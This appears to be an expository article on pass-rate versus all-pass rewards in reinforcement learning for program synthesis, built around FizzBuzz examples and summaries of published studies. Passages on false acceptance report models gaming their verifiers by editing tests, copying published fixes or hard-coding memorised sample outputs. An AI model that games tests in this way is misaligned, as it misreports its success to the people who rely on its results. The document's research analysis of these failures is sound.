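# Partial-credit rewards in program synthesis: when passing more tests does not mean solving the task

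## Programs, tests and rewards in training

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a computer program from a description of what it should do. The description may be a logical specification, a few example inputs and outputs, or a paragraph of ordinary English. In most current work, a large language model reads the English description and writes the code. Developers train such models partly by trial and error. The model writes programs, a computer runs them on tests, and the results determine a reward, which is a number that training is meant to increase.

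Developers can compute that reward in two main ways. They can give a program 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it fails any, or they can give partial credit, most often the share of the tests that the program passes. Both methods give the maximum reward to a program that passes every test. They differ for programs that pass some tests and fail others, and on a hard task a model may write nothing better at the start of training. In 2026, several research groups tested directly whether credit for such programs leads a model towards correct programs or only towards programs that pass many tests.

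### Tests and the verification vector

A task consists of a problem statement and a test suite. Each test pairs an input with the output a correct program should produce. A verifier (ordinary software, not a language model) runs the model's program on every input and compares its outputs with the expected ones. Generated code can do damage, so the verifier runs it in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the machine. It also stops the program after a time limit. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, describe the sandbox they built for Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. On competition problems, they allowed each program three seconds.

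The older alternative was to compare a program's text with that of a reference solution. Chen and colleagues rejected it because every task has a vast number of correct programs that look nothing alike. They also found that BLEU, a measure of textual overlap, often scored wrong programs above correct ones. Running the code avoids this problem. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) treats execution as the most faithful source of reward for code generation wherever tests or a compiler are available.

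Suppose a task $x$ comes with $K$ tests, and let $c_j(x,y)$ be 1 if program $y$ passes test $j$ and 0 if it fails. The list of these outcomes is the program's verification vector:

$$\mathbf{c}(x,y) = (c_1(x,y), \dots, c_K(x,y)).$$

The notation comes from *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026). With three tests, a program that passes the first two and fails the last has the vector (1, 1, 0). Test suites vary in size. MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, has three tests per problem. HumanEval, the set of 164 hand-written problems that Chen and colleagues released with Codex, has an average of 7.7.

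A program whose vector contains only ones is a full-pass program, and the verifier normally accepts it. It may still be wrong, because complete success means doing what the task asks on every valid input, and a test suite checks only some of those inputs.

### Five programs for one task

FizzBuzz is a children's counting game that became a standard beginner's exercise in programming. Given a whole number, the program should return "Fizz" if 3 divides it, "Buzz" if 5 divides it, "FizzBuzz" if both do, and otherwise the number itself. A correct program in the language Python needs only a few lines, where `n % 3 == 0` means that 3 divides `n` without remainder:

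```python
def f(n):
    if n % 15 == 0:
        return "FizzBuzz"
    elif n % 3 == 0:
        return "Fizz"
    elif n % 5 == 0:
        return "Buzz"
    return str(n)
```

The test suite has one test for each number from 1 to 60, as in the training experiment by Yamashita and colleagues from which this example is adapted. Of the 60 inputs, 4 are divisible by both 3 and 5 (15, 30, 45 and 60), 16 by 3 but not 5, 8 by 5 but not 3, and 32 by neither. The table lists five programs that a model might write for the task.

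| Program | What it returns | Inputs it gets right | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The correct output every time | All | 60/60 |
| B | "Fizz" for any multiple of 3, "Buzz" for other multiples of 5, otherwise the number | All except 15, 30, 45 and 60 | 56/60 |
| C | Its input, unchanged | Those that neither 3 nor 5 divides | 32/60 |
| D | The correct word for every multiple of 3 or 5, but an empty string for all other numbers | Multiples of 3 or 5 | 28/60 |
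| E | "FizzBuzz" every time | 15, 30, 45 and 60 | 4/60 |

Program B is the correct program without its first branch. Program D has all three branches, and its only error is in the last line, the fallback for numbers that match none of them. That line determines the output in 32 of the 60 tests.

### From test results to a reward

The all-pass reward, also known as the binary reward, multiplies the entries of the verification vector:

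$$r_{\text{all}}(x,y) = \prod_{j=1}^{K} c_j(x,y).$$

A single zero makes the product zero, so the reward is 1 for a program that passes every test and 0 for any other. Program A earns 1, and B, C, D and E all earn 0. *RefineRL* (2026), a paper on competitive programming, calls this the standard reward in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for code. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) gives the same formula and adds that the reward is reliable only when the test suite is complete and its expected outputs are trustworthy.

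The pass-rate reward takes the average of the entries instead:

$$r_{\text{rate}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} c_j(x,y).$$

Program A again receives a reward of 1. The others now receive 0.93 (B), 0.53 (C), 0.47 (D) and 0.07 (E). The reward depends only on the number of ones in the vector, so two programs that pass opposite halves of a suite receive the same reward.

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists four training projects that use the pass rate in some form. PRIME uses it as the reward in its coding experiments, and CURE builds on it to train one model to write both programs and tests. Xiaomi's MiMo weights tests by difficulty. DELTA starts with the pass rate and later switches to the all-pass reward. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) follows PRIME and gives the usual reason, that the pass rate is a denser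 learning signal than the all-pass reward.

One of the rewards compared in *RefineRL* gives partial credit only for the tests a program passes before its first failure. If the FizzBuzz tests run in numerical order, program B first fails at 15 and earns 14/60, or 0.23, while program D fails the first test and earns nothing. Unlike the plain pass rate, this reward depends heavily on the order of the tests.

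Other designs give credit in stages, starting before any output is correct. In *SecureCodeRL* (2026), a program earns 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The share of tests passed determines only the remaining 0.4. Program E, which prints the same word whatever the input, would earn about 0.63. *SecureCodeRL* uses stages because many of the model's failures were crashes or programs that printed nothing, and a reward based only on outputs gives a crash the same score as a near miss.

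### One round of training

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. For each task, it defines a probability distribution over the programs it might write, and training shifts that distribution.

A round begins with a batch of tasks. For each task, the training software samples several programs, called a rollout group, from the policy. The verifier runs every program on the task's test suite, and a formula such as one of those above turns each verification vector into a reward. The software then compares each reward with a baseline, usually the group's average, and changes the model's parameters to make programs with rewards above the baseline more probable and those below it less probable. The difference between a program's reward and the baseline is its advantage, which different algorithms scale in different ways. The next round samples from the changed policy.

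In Li and colleagues' experiments, each training round sampled 16 programs for each of 64 tasks, or 1,024 programs in all. A training run had 768 rounds, so the model wrote close to 800,000 programs. Each batch was used for a single update.

A language model writes a program token by token (a token is a word or part of one), but it receives only one reward, at the end, because the verifier cannot run half a program. The update therefore raises or lowers the probability of the whole program, including both correct and faulty lines. When program D scores below the baseline, its three correct branches become less probable along with its wrong fallback.

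In the basic setting, the update uses only one number per program, so training cannot use information that the reward formula discards, such as which tests the program failed. Some methods provide more information. For example, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, also train models that take the test results of a first attempt as input and then generate another.

Finally, a program's reward matters only relative to the average reward in its group. A program that receives 0.9 becomes more probable if the average is 0.5 and less probable if it is 0.95. If every program in the group receives the same reward, their probabilities don't change.

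### Measuring the trained model

Researchers usually report the result of training as pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ programs sampled for a task passes every test. A policy whose programs pass in full with probability $p$ has a pass@k of $1-(1-p)^k$. In practice $p$ is unknown, and putting an estimate of it into that formula gives results that are too low on average. Chen and colleagues, who took the measure over from earlier work on translating pseudocode, therefore sample a larger number $n$ of programs, count the $m$ full-pass programs among them, and compute

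$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ programs drawn without replacement from the $n$ all fail. If 2 of 16 programs pass every test, pass@4 is 0.45, while the naive formula gives 0.41. The published score is the average over all tasks in a benchmark.

For $k=1$, pass@k is the share of sampled programs that pass every test, so a policy's expected all-pass reward on a task equals its pass@1 on that task's tests. The expected pass-rate reward need not equal this measure, which researchers use to judge the result.

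The choice between the two scores came up in evaluation before it became an issue in training. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021) introduced a large set of competition problems and reported two figures for each model: strict accuracy, the share of problems on which the program passed every test, and the test case average, the mean share of tests passed. It included the second because models were still so weak that strict accuracy might hide real improvement, and it suggested that later work might drop it. Chen and colleagues did so the same year, reporting only strict accuracy. A lenient score does limited harm in an evaluation, where a reader can also look at the strict score, but a lenient reward in training changes the model itself.

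### Earlier uses of partly correct output

Scoring programs by how nearly right their output is predates language models. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2013), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, used it to search for faster versions of short machine-code programs. Their system made random changes to a program and kept any change that lowered a penalty. It sometimes also kept changes that raised the penalty, which helped the search escape dead ends. Part of the penalty was the number of bits by which the candidate's output differed from the original program's output on a set of test inputs. A formal proof of equivalence would have been a stricter check, but the available software could complete fewer than 100 proofs a second, far too few for this kind of search. The bit count also distinguished almost correct programs from worse ones, which could guide the search where a yes-or-no answer could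 not. The system still used formal proof to check the most promising candidates.

Abolafia, Norouzi and colleagues (2018) came closer to present practice in *Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training*. They trained a small neural network to write programs in a language with only eight commands, ran the programs on test cases, and used the scores as reward. They considered a reward of 1 for correct output and 0 for anything else hopelessly sparse, because all the programs one edit away from a correct one may receive no reward. They wrote that, in practice, the reward had to be somewhat graded for any learning to take place.

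Both systems gave credit within a test, for output that resembled the correct output, whereas the pass rate gives credit only for whole tests. They also needed partial credit only to guide a search to one good program for one task, after which the scores had no further use. But the rewards used to train a language model affect every program it writes afterwards.

### The case for partial credit

The argument for rewarding a language model by pass rate has four premises.

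1. When no program in a rollout group passes every test, the all-pass reward gives no signal for that task.
2. The pass rate does give a signal there, because programs that fall short differ in how many tests they pass.
3. That signal favours programs from which a correct program is easier to reach.
4. Following the signal therefore yields more complete solutions.

If a rollout group consists of programs B, C, D and E, every program earns 0 under the all-pass reward, so the average is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. The computing time spent on it is wasted, and nearly every group is like this on a task that the model almost never solves. The model may still succeed on other tasks in the same batch, and what it learns from them may help with the hard task later.

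Under the pass-rate reward, the same four programs average 0.5. Programs B and C score above that average and become more probable, while D and E score below it and become less probable. A group can still produce no signal, since four copies of program C would all earn 0.53 and leave the policy unchanged. But a signal is far more common than under the all-pass reward. Wang and colleagues found that the share of groups without one was substantially smaller under the plain pass rate.

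The argument so far is mostly arithmetic about rewards. No reward formula can establish that the signal favours programs closer to a correct one, because that also depends on the programs and the policy that writes them. Wang and colleagues support the claim by observing that passing some tests, unlike failing completely, is verifiable evidence that part of the required behaviour is already there. Program B supports their view, since it is only one branch short of correct. However, the update that makes B more likely also makes C more likely, though C contains none of the game's logic, and makes D less likely, though D contains nearly all of it.

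Even if partial credit usually points the right way, it leads to more complete solutions only if the policy moves on from partly correct programs once it has learned to write them. The policy must also end up solving more tasks than it would have if it had been rewarded only for its rare full successes. Wang and colleagues, who want to use partial credit, warn that a denser reward is not necessarily better.

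## Complete success, acceptance and partial reward

Correctness, acceptance by the verifier, and a high partial reward are separate properties of a program. The training software has access only to acceptance and reward.

Complete success depends only on the program and the task. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) write it as $r^*(x,y)$ in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, where $r^*(x,y)$ is 1 if program $y$ meets the requirements of task $x$ on every valid input and 0 otherwise. If the task has a time limit, the program must meet that too.

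Acceptance, $V(x,y)$, is the verifier's decision, normally 1 for a program that passes every test and 0 for any other. The partial reward considered here is the pass rate, $r_{\text{rate}}(x,y)$. Both depend on the test suite, so changing the tests can change either value for the same program.

If the verifier and the reward use the same test suite, an accepted program always has a pass rate of 1. But neither acceptance nor the pass rate always matches complete success, and small changes to the FizzBuzz suite from the previous section are enough to produce a mismatch.

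| Program | Test suite | Complete success | Accepted | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, which never returns "FizzBuzz" | Inputs 1 to 14 only | No | Yes | 1 |
| A, the correct program | All 60 inputs, with "Fizz" as the expected output for 30 | Yes | No | 0.98 |
| B | All 60 inputs, correct expected outputs | No | No | 0.93 |
| A | All 60 inputs, with the expected words in lower case | Yes | No | 0.53 |

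The smallest input divisible by both 3 and 5 is 15, so a suite that stops at 14 cannot distinguish program B from a correct one. In the second row, one wrong entry in the suite is enough to reject a correct program. In the last row, program A passes only the 32 tests that expect a plain number, which gives it the same pass rate as program C, which returns its input unchanged.

### False acceptance and false rejection

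A false acceptance occurs when the verifier accepts a program that is not a complete success. A false rejection occurs when it rejects a program that is. Many papers call these errors false positives and false negatives. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) studies rewards for coding agents, which are models that work on whole software projects by running commands and editing files. It describes how false acceptances reinforce incorrect behaviour and false rejections penalise correct behaviour, so the model learns from erroneous updates in both cases.

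The harm from accepting a wrong program depends on the rest of the rollout group. Suppose a group contains one correct program and three wrong ones, and training uses the all-pass reward. With a perfect verifier, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct program has an advantage (its reward minus the average) of 0.75. If the verifier also accepts one wrong program, the average rises to 0.5, and both accepted programs have an advantage of 0.5. If the verifier accepts all four, every advantage is zero and the group gives no training signal.

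If the verifier rejects the correct program along with the three wrong ones, all four earn 0, and a rare success on a hard task is not reinforced. If it rejects the correct program but accepts a wrong one, the update makes the correct program less likely. A faulty test can cause this in every round, because every correct program fails it.

Using the pass rate reduces the effect of a single faulty test but does not eliminate it. With the wrong entry for input 30, program A drops from 60 passes to 59. Program B returns "Fizz" for 30, so it rises from 56 to 57, and the gap between them shrinks from four tests to two.

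Some false acceptances occur when an incorrect program happens to pass because the test suite has gaps. Others occur when a model exploits the verifier, for example by editing the tests or finding the published fix online. The Qwen Team classes this behaviour, known as reward hacking, as a special case of false acceptance. A copied fix may be correct, so accepting it is an error only if the aim is for the model to work out the fix itself, as the team intended.

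### Tests as one-sided evidence

A test is sound if every correct program passes it. Failing a sound test therefore proves that a program is wrong, since the test's input is a counterexample. Passing all the tests in a suite proves only that no input in the suite exposes an error.

Xu and colleagues call this situation one-sided verifiability, and they measured how one-sided the evidence is. They sampled programs from two language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, before any reinforcement learning. A verifier judged the programs using only the public tests from three collections of competition problems, and the researchers compared its decisions with labels of true correctness. The results for Qwen3-4B were as follows.

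| Collection | Share of wrong programs that the tests reject | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| TACO | 87.9% | 64.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 89.2% | 24.0% |
| CodeContests | 91.3% | 20.7% |

The tests reject about nine in ten wrong programs in every collection, but almost two thirds of the programs they accept on TACO are wrong because the model rarely solves TACO tasks. The TACO figures imply that about 938 of every 1,000 sampled programs were wrong. The tests accept 12.1% of those, or 113 programs, along with only 62 correct ones. On LiveCodeBench the model was right about a quarter of the time, so at a similar rate of false acceptance the tests accept about 80 wrong programs along with 255 correct ones. False acceptances therefore do the most harm on tasks that a model rarely solves, which are also the tasks where developers most want extra signal.

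Some programs give correct outputs only on the known tests. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, inspected 700 programs from a model they had trained on competition problems. In 56, the model had hard-coded sample inputs and outputs it had memorised, and another four returned a constant or a similar guess. All but one of these 60 programs failed on the hidden tests, and the exception also contained a correct general algorithm. A test suite containing only the samples could have accepted many of the 59 that failed.

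Because rejection shows that a program is wrong but acceptance does not prove it right, Xu and colleagues never directly reward acceptance. Their method lowers the probability of rejected programs and treats accepted ones as unlabelled. It scales each reduction by the share of accepted programs in the group, so a group with none has no effect. They compared it with GRPO, a common group-based training algorithm that raises the probability of accepted programs. For the smaller model, their method increased pass@16 from 43.75% to 50.47% on CodeContests and from 15.89% to 19.52% on TACO. These gains fit the view that rewarding false acceptances is harmful, but they do not isolate that effect, because the method also uses a different rule for how much to lower the probability of a rejected program.

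The method relies on tests rejecting only incorrect programs. Xu and colleagues assume that every correct program passes the public tests, so they give those tests a perfect score for this.

### Random and systematic errors

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model a verifier that errs in both directions. It accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho_0$ and rejects a correct one with probability $\rho_1$. If $\tilde{R}$ is the reward the verifier gives and $R^*$ is the reward the answer deserves, then

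$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{R} \mid R^*] = (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)R^* + \rho_0.$$

With $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.2$, a correct answer receives an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to 0.7. In the simplest form of the training update, the constant $\rho_0$ cancels against the baseline, so the expected update gets smaller but keeps its direction.

This reassuring result depends on the two error rates being the same for every task and answer. Cai and colleagues note that real verifiers often violate this condition. To test the effect, they trained a small model on mathematics problems, with a false-acceptance rate of 0.2 and a false-rejection rate of either 0.05 or 0.45, depending on the answer's format. The untrained model averaged 20.3% over six mathematics benchmarks, and training on the noisy rewards reduced this to 17.6%. Two methods of correcting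 for the noise raised the average to 31.2% and 31.9%, even though both assume constant error rates.

The experiment tested one model and did not involve program synthesis. But a test suite's errors are, if anything, less random. A suite with no input divisible by 15 always accepts program B, and a faulty test rejects every correct program. Such errors do not average out over many samples, and each round of training rewards the same mistake.

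### Wrong expected outputs

Tests are more likely to be faulty when language models write them. Wu and colleagues used a language model to generate the test inputs for their training tasks. They had no trusted solution to supply the correct outputs, so they ran several model-written solutions on each input and took the most common output as the expected one.

They checked this vote on 500 existing problems with known answers, keeping 20 tests for each. When the vote used eight solutions, 5.27% of the expected outputs were wrong.

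Suppose that errors of this kind strike each test independently with probability $\varepsilon$. The probability that a suite of $K$ tests contains at least one is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^K.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.0527$ and $K = 20$, this probability is $1 - 0.9473^{20}$, or about 66%. The all-pass reward would give a correct program 0 on about two tasks in three. Its pass rate would still average about 95%, because on average only one of the 20 tests would be faulty. The probability of at least one wrong output rises from 24% with five tests to more than 99% with 100, while the average pass rate of a correct program remains 95%. Adding tests of this quality therefore makes the all-pass reward reject more correct programs as well as more wrong ones.

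Wu and colleagues, who train with the pass rate, similarly defend it by arguing that a wrong expected output shifts a graded score a little but can flip an all-or-nothing one. They add that all eight programs in a group run on the same tests, so a shift that affects them equally cancels out when the software compares their scores.

Both points are much weaker if the errors are correlated, and the data in *X-Coder* suggest that they are. If the voting solutions made independent mistakes, adding voters should quickly remove most errors, but going from four voters to 16 reduced the error rate only from 5.61% to 4.87%. In a separate comparison with four voters, replacing two solutions from one model with two from a different model raised accuracy from 89.91% to 92.55%, as one would expect if solutions from the same model tend to share mistakes. That comparison also started from an error rate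 of about 10%, so the method's error rate is not fixed at 5.27%.

Errors in the solutions also cluster. On the same kind of problems, Wu and colleagues selected the best of eight solutions for each task and checked it against the true tests. The selected solutions passed 92.15% of the tests on average. If each problem had 20 tests and failures were independent, about 19% of solutions would pass every test, but 85% did. The remaining 15% must have failed about half of their tests on average.

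Wrong expected outputs may cluster in the same way. If half the outputs in each faulty suite are wrong, an overall error rate of 5.27% means that about 10.5% of suites are faulty. The all-pass reward would then reject correct programs on about one task in ten instead of two in three, but a correct program's pass rate on those tasks would be 0.5 instead of 0.95.

A wrong expected output also doesn't lower every program's score equally. It is the answer that most of the voting solutions gave, so a model that tends to make similar errors may well produce it too. If a developer generated the FizzBuzz outputs by running program B, then B would pass all 60 tests and the correct program would pass 56. Both the pass-rate reward and the all-pass reward would rank B first. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that correlated errors, and errors that depend on the solution, remain a limitation.

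They also had people check 150 of their synthetic tasks, drawn from the data for an earlier training stage that does not use rewards. The expected outputs were wrong in 12.7% of the tasks. In 94% of these cases, the cause was that the task asked for a function without specifying its input and output format, and the resulting tests expected empty output. A correct program is unlikely to pass such a test under either reward. The researchers added a filter to remove these tasks.

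### Training on weak test suites

In *Themis*, a paper from the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Ye, Liu and colleagues compared models trained on weaker and stronger test suites. They were concerned with two kinds of program that weak suites accept. Some are wrong, and others, which they call slow positives, give the right outputs but run too slowly.

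The Themis system has a language model write two programs, one that generates test inputs and one that checks whether each input obeys the limits in the problem statement. A known correct solution then supplies the expected outputs, which avoids the voting errors described above. Finally, the system reduces each suite to about 20 tests, chosen for how well they expose faulty solutions that language models wrote for the purpose. With the strongest model as author, the reduced suites caught 94.7% of the faulty solutions, compared with 89.3% for the original TACO suites. Roughly 4,000 TACO problems had five tests or fewer.

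In the training experiment, Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which already wrote code fairly well, on 10,000 randomly chosen tasks from KodCode, a synthetic dataset. The average reward quickly rose to nearly 1, so advantages fell close to zero and the model barely changed. The table shows the results on LiveCodeBench and the average over three benchmarks.

| Training data | LiveCodeBench | Average of three benchmarks |
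|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9 | 57.2 |
| 10,000 random KodCode tasks | 16.4 | 56.7 |
| 10,000 KodCode tasks, without those that were easy or had few tests | 17.5 | 57.7 |
| Filtered KodCode tasks with Themis tests | 19.4 | 58.8 |

According to the paper's text, training on the filtered tasks still left the model below its starting point, but the published averages put it half a point above. The last two rows give the cleanest comparison, because the filter changes both which problems the model trains on and how well their tests work. Better tests added 1.9 points on LiveCodeBench and 1.1 on the average. These gains are modest but in the expected direction, and the collapse of the training signal is a clearer finding than either of them.

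### Stricter tests without more solved problems

In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) tested whether a suite that catches more errors produces a model that solves more problems. They trained several copies of the same model on the same competition problems and varied only the number of tests that counted. The loosest reward required a program to pass every test with an input shorter than 100 characters. Stricter versions raised the limit tenfold at a time, keeping all the earlier tests, and the strictest required every test. Each reward was all-or-nothing on its own tests, so the study concerns false acceptance, not partial credit.

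Tests with short inputs cannot show that a program is inefficient. A method that tries every combination may work for ten numbers and take years for 10,000. The verifier accepts such a program under a loose reward, although the program fails the task as set.

The researchers then evaluated every model on the full tests of LiveCodeBench. They ordered the tests by input size and classified each failing program by the first test it failed. On hard problems, models trained with stricter rewards ran out of time or memory less often, as intended, but they gave more wrong answers, and the share of problems solved hardly changed. The pattern was the same whether the model wrote code directly, could run code while reasoning, or worked in a terminal.

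Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited ability. For a hard problem, an efficient algorithm is harder to find and implement than a slow one, so a model under pressure to be efficient replaces slow programs with fast ones that contain mistakes. The full test suite rejects both, so the number of solved problems stays about the same. The results for different model sizes support this explanation. With 32 billion parameters, the trade-off appeared only on hard problems, but with 7 billion it already appeared on medium ones.

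A program that runs out of time may also be wrong, so the apparent trade-off could come from how the researchers labelled failures. To check this, they reran these programs with 100 times the time limit, and between 16% and 40% passed every test. For those that still ran out of time, they used a language model as judge and checked disputed cases by hand. In all, they relabelled between 5% and 32% of the resource failures as wrong answers, and the trade-off remained.

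A flat average also hides changes in which problems a model solves. Zheng and colleagues combined the parameters of a loosely trained model with those of a strictly trained one to create a range of intermediate and more extreme models. All of these models solved the same 24.4% of the hard problems, and none of them solved another 28.5%. Some models solved problems in the remaining 47.2% that others did not. Closing the gap in the tests removed the slow programs that the loose reward had encouraged, but it did not enable the model to replace them with correct fast ones.

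### Tests that reject correct work

Competition problems specify exactly what a program should print. Tasks from real software projects are less precise, and false rejection is a larger problem there. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 such tasks, the model receives a project's source code and a description of a fault or missing feature. The verifier then runs tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix.

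OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved reliably. The auditors found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests were so narrow that they rejected correct work. The audit selected tasks that a capable model often failed, so these percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if all the other tasks are sound, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, are flawed.

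In an example OpenAI gives from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, one of the test files imports a function called `get_annotation`. A model that fixes the fault but gives its function another name fails before any test of behaviour can run. In an example from the mathematics library sympy, the developers had fixed three faults at once, and the tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one. Models often fix that one correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

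OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some tasks are too strict and others are vague or misleading, so not all of the 30% involve false rejection. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because it had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

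Developers also build training tasks from the same kind of material as these benchmarks. The Qwen Team's software turns changes to public projects into tasks and checks that each task's tests fail on the faulty version and pass on the project's own fix. This shows that the tests can tell those two versions apart, but not that they would accept a different correct fix.

The team therefore built a judge, a language model that explores each project and assesses whether the instructions are clear and the tests match them. Measured against human labels, about 76% of the matches it reported between tests and instructions were correct, and it found 87% of all the true matches. When the team used it to filter training tasks, the trained model improved on two benchmarks and did about as well as before on SWE-bench Verified.

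The judge also found a much larger share of low-quality tasks among the unfiltered tasks that the model never solved than among those it solved often. A task with no full-pass programs may therefore be difficult, or it may have tests that a correct program cannot pass. The pass rate can give a signal in both cases, but if the tests are faulty, a higher pass rate may not bring the model any closer to solving the task.

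## How counting passed tests orders programs and policies

Even if every test is sound and every expected output is right, a reward has to compare programs that fail in different ways. The test results alone decide some of these comparisons, and the rest depend on how the reward formula adds up the results.

### Dominance and incomparability

Program $y$ dominates program $y'$ if it passes every test that $y'$ passes and at least one more. In terms of the verification vectors,

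$$y \succ y' \iff c_j(x,y) \ge c_j(x,y') \text{ for every } j \text{ and } c_j(x,y) > c_j(x,y') \text{ for at least one } j.$$

If each program passes a test that the other fails, the two are incomparable. Two programs with identical vectors are also unordered. Dominance is a strict partial order, meaning that no program dominates itself, and if $y$ dominates $y'$ and $y'$ dominates $y''$, then $y$ dominates $y''$.

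Among the five FizzBuzz programs, the correct program A dominates the other four. That leaves six pairs.

| Pair | Tests only the first passes | Tests only the second passes | Dominance | Higher pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 24 | 0 | B dominates C | B |
| D and E | 24 | 0 | D dominates E | D |
| B and D | 32 | 4 | Incomparable | B |
| B and E | 56 | 4 | Incomparable | B |
| C and D | 32 | 28 | Incomparable | C |
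| C and E | 32 | 4 | Incomparable | C |

The all-pass reward does not reflect the two dominance relations in this table, because B, C, D and E all earn 0. The pass-rate reward preserves both and also orders the four incomparable pairs.

A reward cannot avoid such additions by giving incomparable programs equal scores. If B had the same score as both D and E, then D and E would have equal scores, although D dominates E. Yamashita and colleagues make this argument with three programs, which is why they train on the dominance relations directly instead of converting them into a reward.

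Dominance also tends to become rarer as a suite grows. If two programs each passed every test with probability one half, independently, the probability that one dominated the other would be $2\left[(3/4)^K - (1/2)^K\right]$, which is 59% for three tests and 0.6% for 20. Real test results are far from independent, because a program with one faulty branch fails all the tests that reach it. Dominance is therefore more common in practice than it would be under independence.

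### How the choice of tests sets the order

The pass rate ranks B and C above D and E because 32 of the 60 inputs are divisible by neither 3 nor 5. If the suite contained only the inputs 1, 2, 15, 30, 45 and 60, programs D and E would pass four tests each, and B and C would pass two each. That would reverse all four comparisons that the pass rate added.

A much smaller change would put D ahead of C. If the original suite had five more tests on multiples of 3, D would pass 33 tests and C would pass 32. The programs would be the same, and both suites would be reasonable for the task.

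The suite also affects dominance, but in a more limited way, because neither adding tests nor removing them can by itself reverse a dominance relation. On the six-input suite, B no longer dominates C. No input there is divisible by exactly one of 3 and 5, so the two programs have identical vectors. Removing tests can turn dominance into a tie like this one, or make one program dominate another when the two were incomparable. Adding tests can make two programs incomparable when one used to dominate, if the weaker program passes a new test that the stronger one fails.

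Developers sometimes give tests different weights. The reward is then

$$r_w(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j\, c_j(x,y), \qquad w_j > 0,$$

and the pass rate is the case in which every weight is $1/K$. To compare two programs, let $P$ be the set of tests that only $y$ passes and $Q$ the set that only $y'$ passes. All other tests cancel, so

$$r_w(x,y) - r_w(x,y') = \sum_{j \in P} w_j - \sum_{j \in Q} w_j.$$

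If $y$ dominates $y'$, then $Q$ is empty and $P$ is not, so the difference is positive for any positive weights. If the programs are incomparable, both sets are nonempty. The difference is then positive when the weights on the tests in $P$ are large enough, and negative when those on the tests in $Q$ are large enough. Therefore, one program scores higher than another under every choice of positive weights exactly when it dominates the other.

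A developer can reverse the order of any one incomparable pair by changing the weights, but cannot set the order of every pair independently. B's score minus D's score equals the total weight of the inputs divisible by neither 3 nor 5, minus the total weight of the inputs divisible by both. C's score minus E's score is the same. So a developer who changes the weights to rank D, which has three correct branches, above B also ranks E, which prints "FizzBuzz" every time, above C.

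Copying a test has the same effect as raising its weight. With nine copies of each of the tests for 15, 30, 45 and 60, the suite has 92 tests, of which D passes 60 and B passes 56. A developer who never chooses weights therefore still sets them by how many tests they write for each kind of input. On the original suite, the one wrong line in program D makes it fail 32 tests, eight times as many as program B fails because of its missing branch.

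*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example of when equal weights are harmless. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its reward is the number of rooms it cleans. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a less valuable set of rooms never earns a higher reward than a more valuable one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, cleaning the attic and the bedroom earns a higher reward than cleaning the kitchen alone, though the two rooms together are worth only 2.5.

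### From programs to policies

A reward also ranks policies, through its expected value over the programs they write:

$$J_r(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

The all-pass and pass-rate rewards are both highest for programs that pass every test. If the policy can write such a program, the best policies under both rewards are therefore those that write only such programs. Other policies can rank differently under the two rewards.

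A policy that always writes program B has an expected pass rate of 56/60, or 0.933, and never solves the task. Compare it with a policy that writes the correct program A with probability $p$ and program E otherwise. Its expected pass rate is

$$p + \frac{1-p}{15} = \frac{1 + 14p}{15},$$

which exceeds 14/15 only if $p$ is greater than 13/14, or about 0.929. A policy that solves the task nine times out of ten therefore ranks below one that never solves it. At $p = 0.5$, the expected pass rate is only 0.533, yet four samples would include a correct program 94% of the time.

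A high average pass rate does guarantee some full passes, but only when it is very close to 1. A program that is not a full-pass program fails at least one of the $K$ tests, so its pass rate is at most $1 - 1/K$. If $m$ is a policy's expected pass rate and $s$ is its probability of writing a full-pass program, it follows that

$$s \ge 1 - K(1-m).$$

With 60 tests, the right-hand side is positive only if $m$ exceeds 59/60, or 98.33%. The threshold rises with the number of tests, so the same average gives a weaker guarantee on a larger suite.

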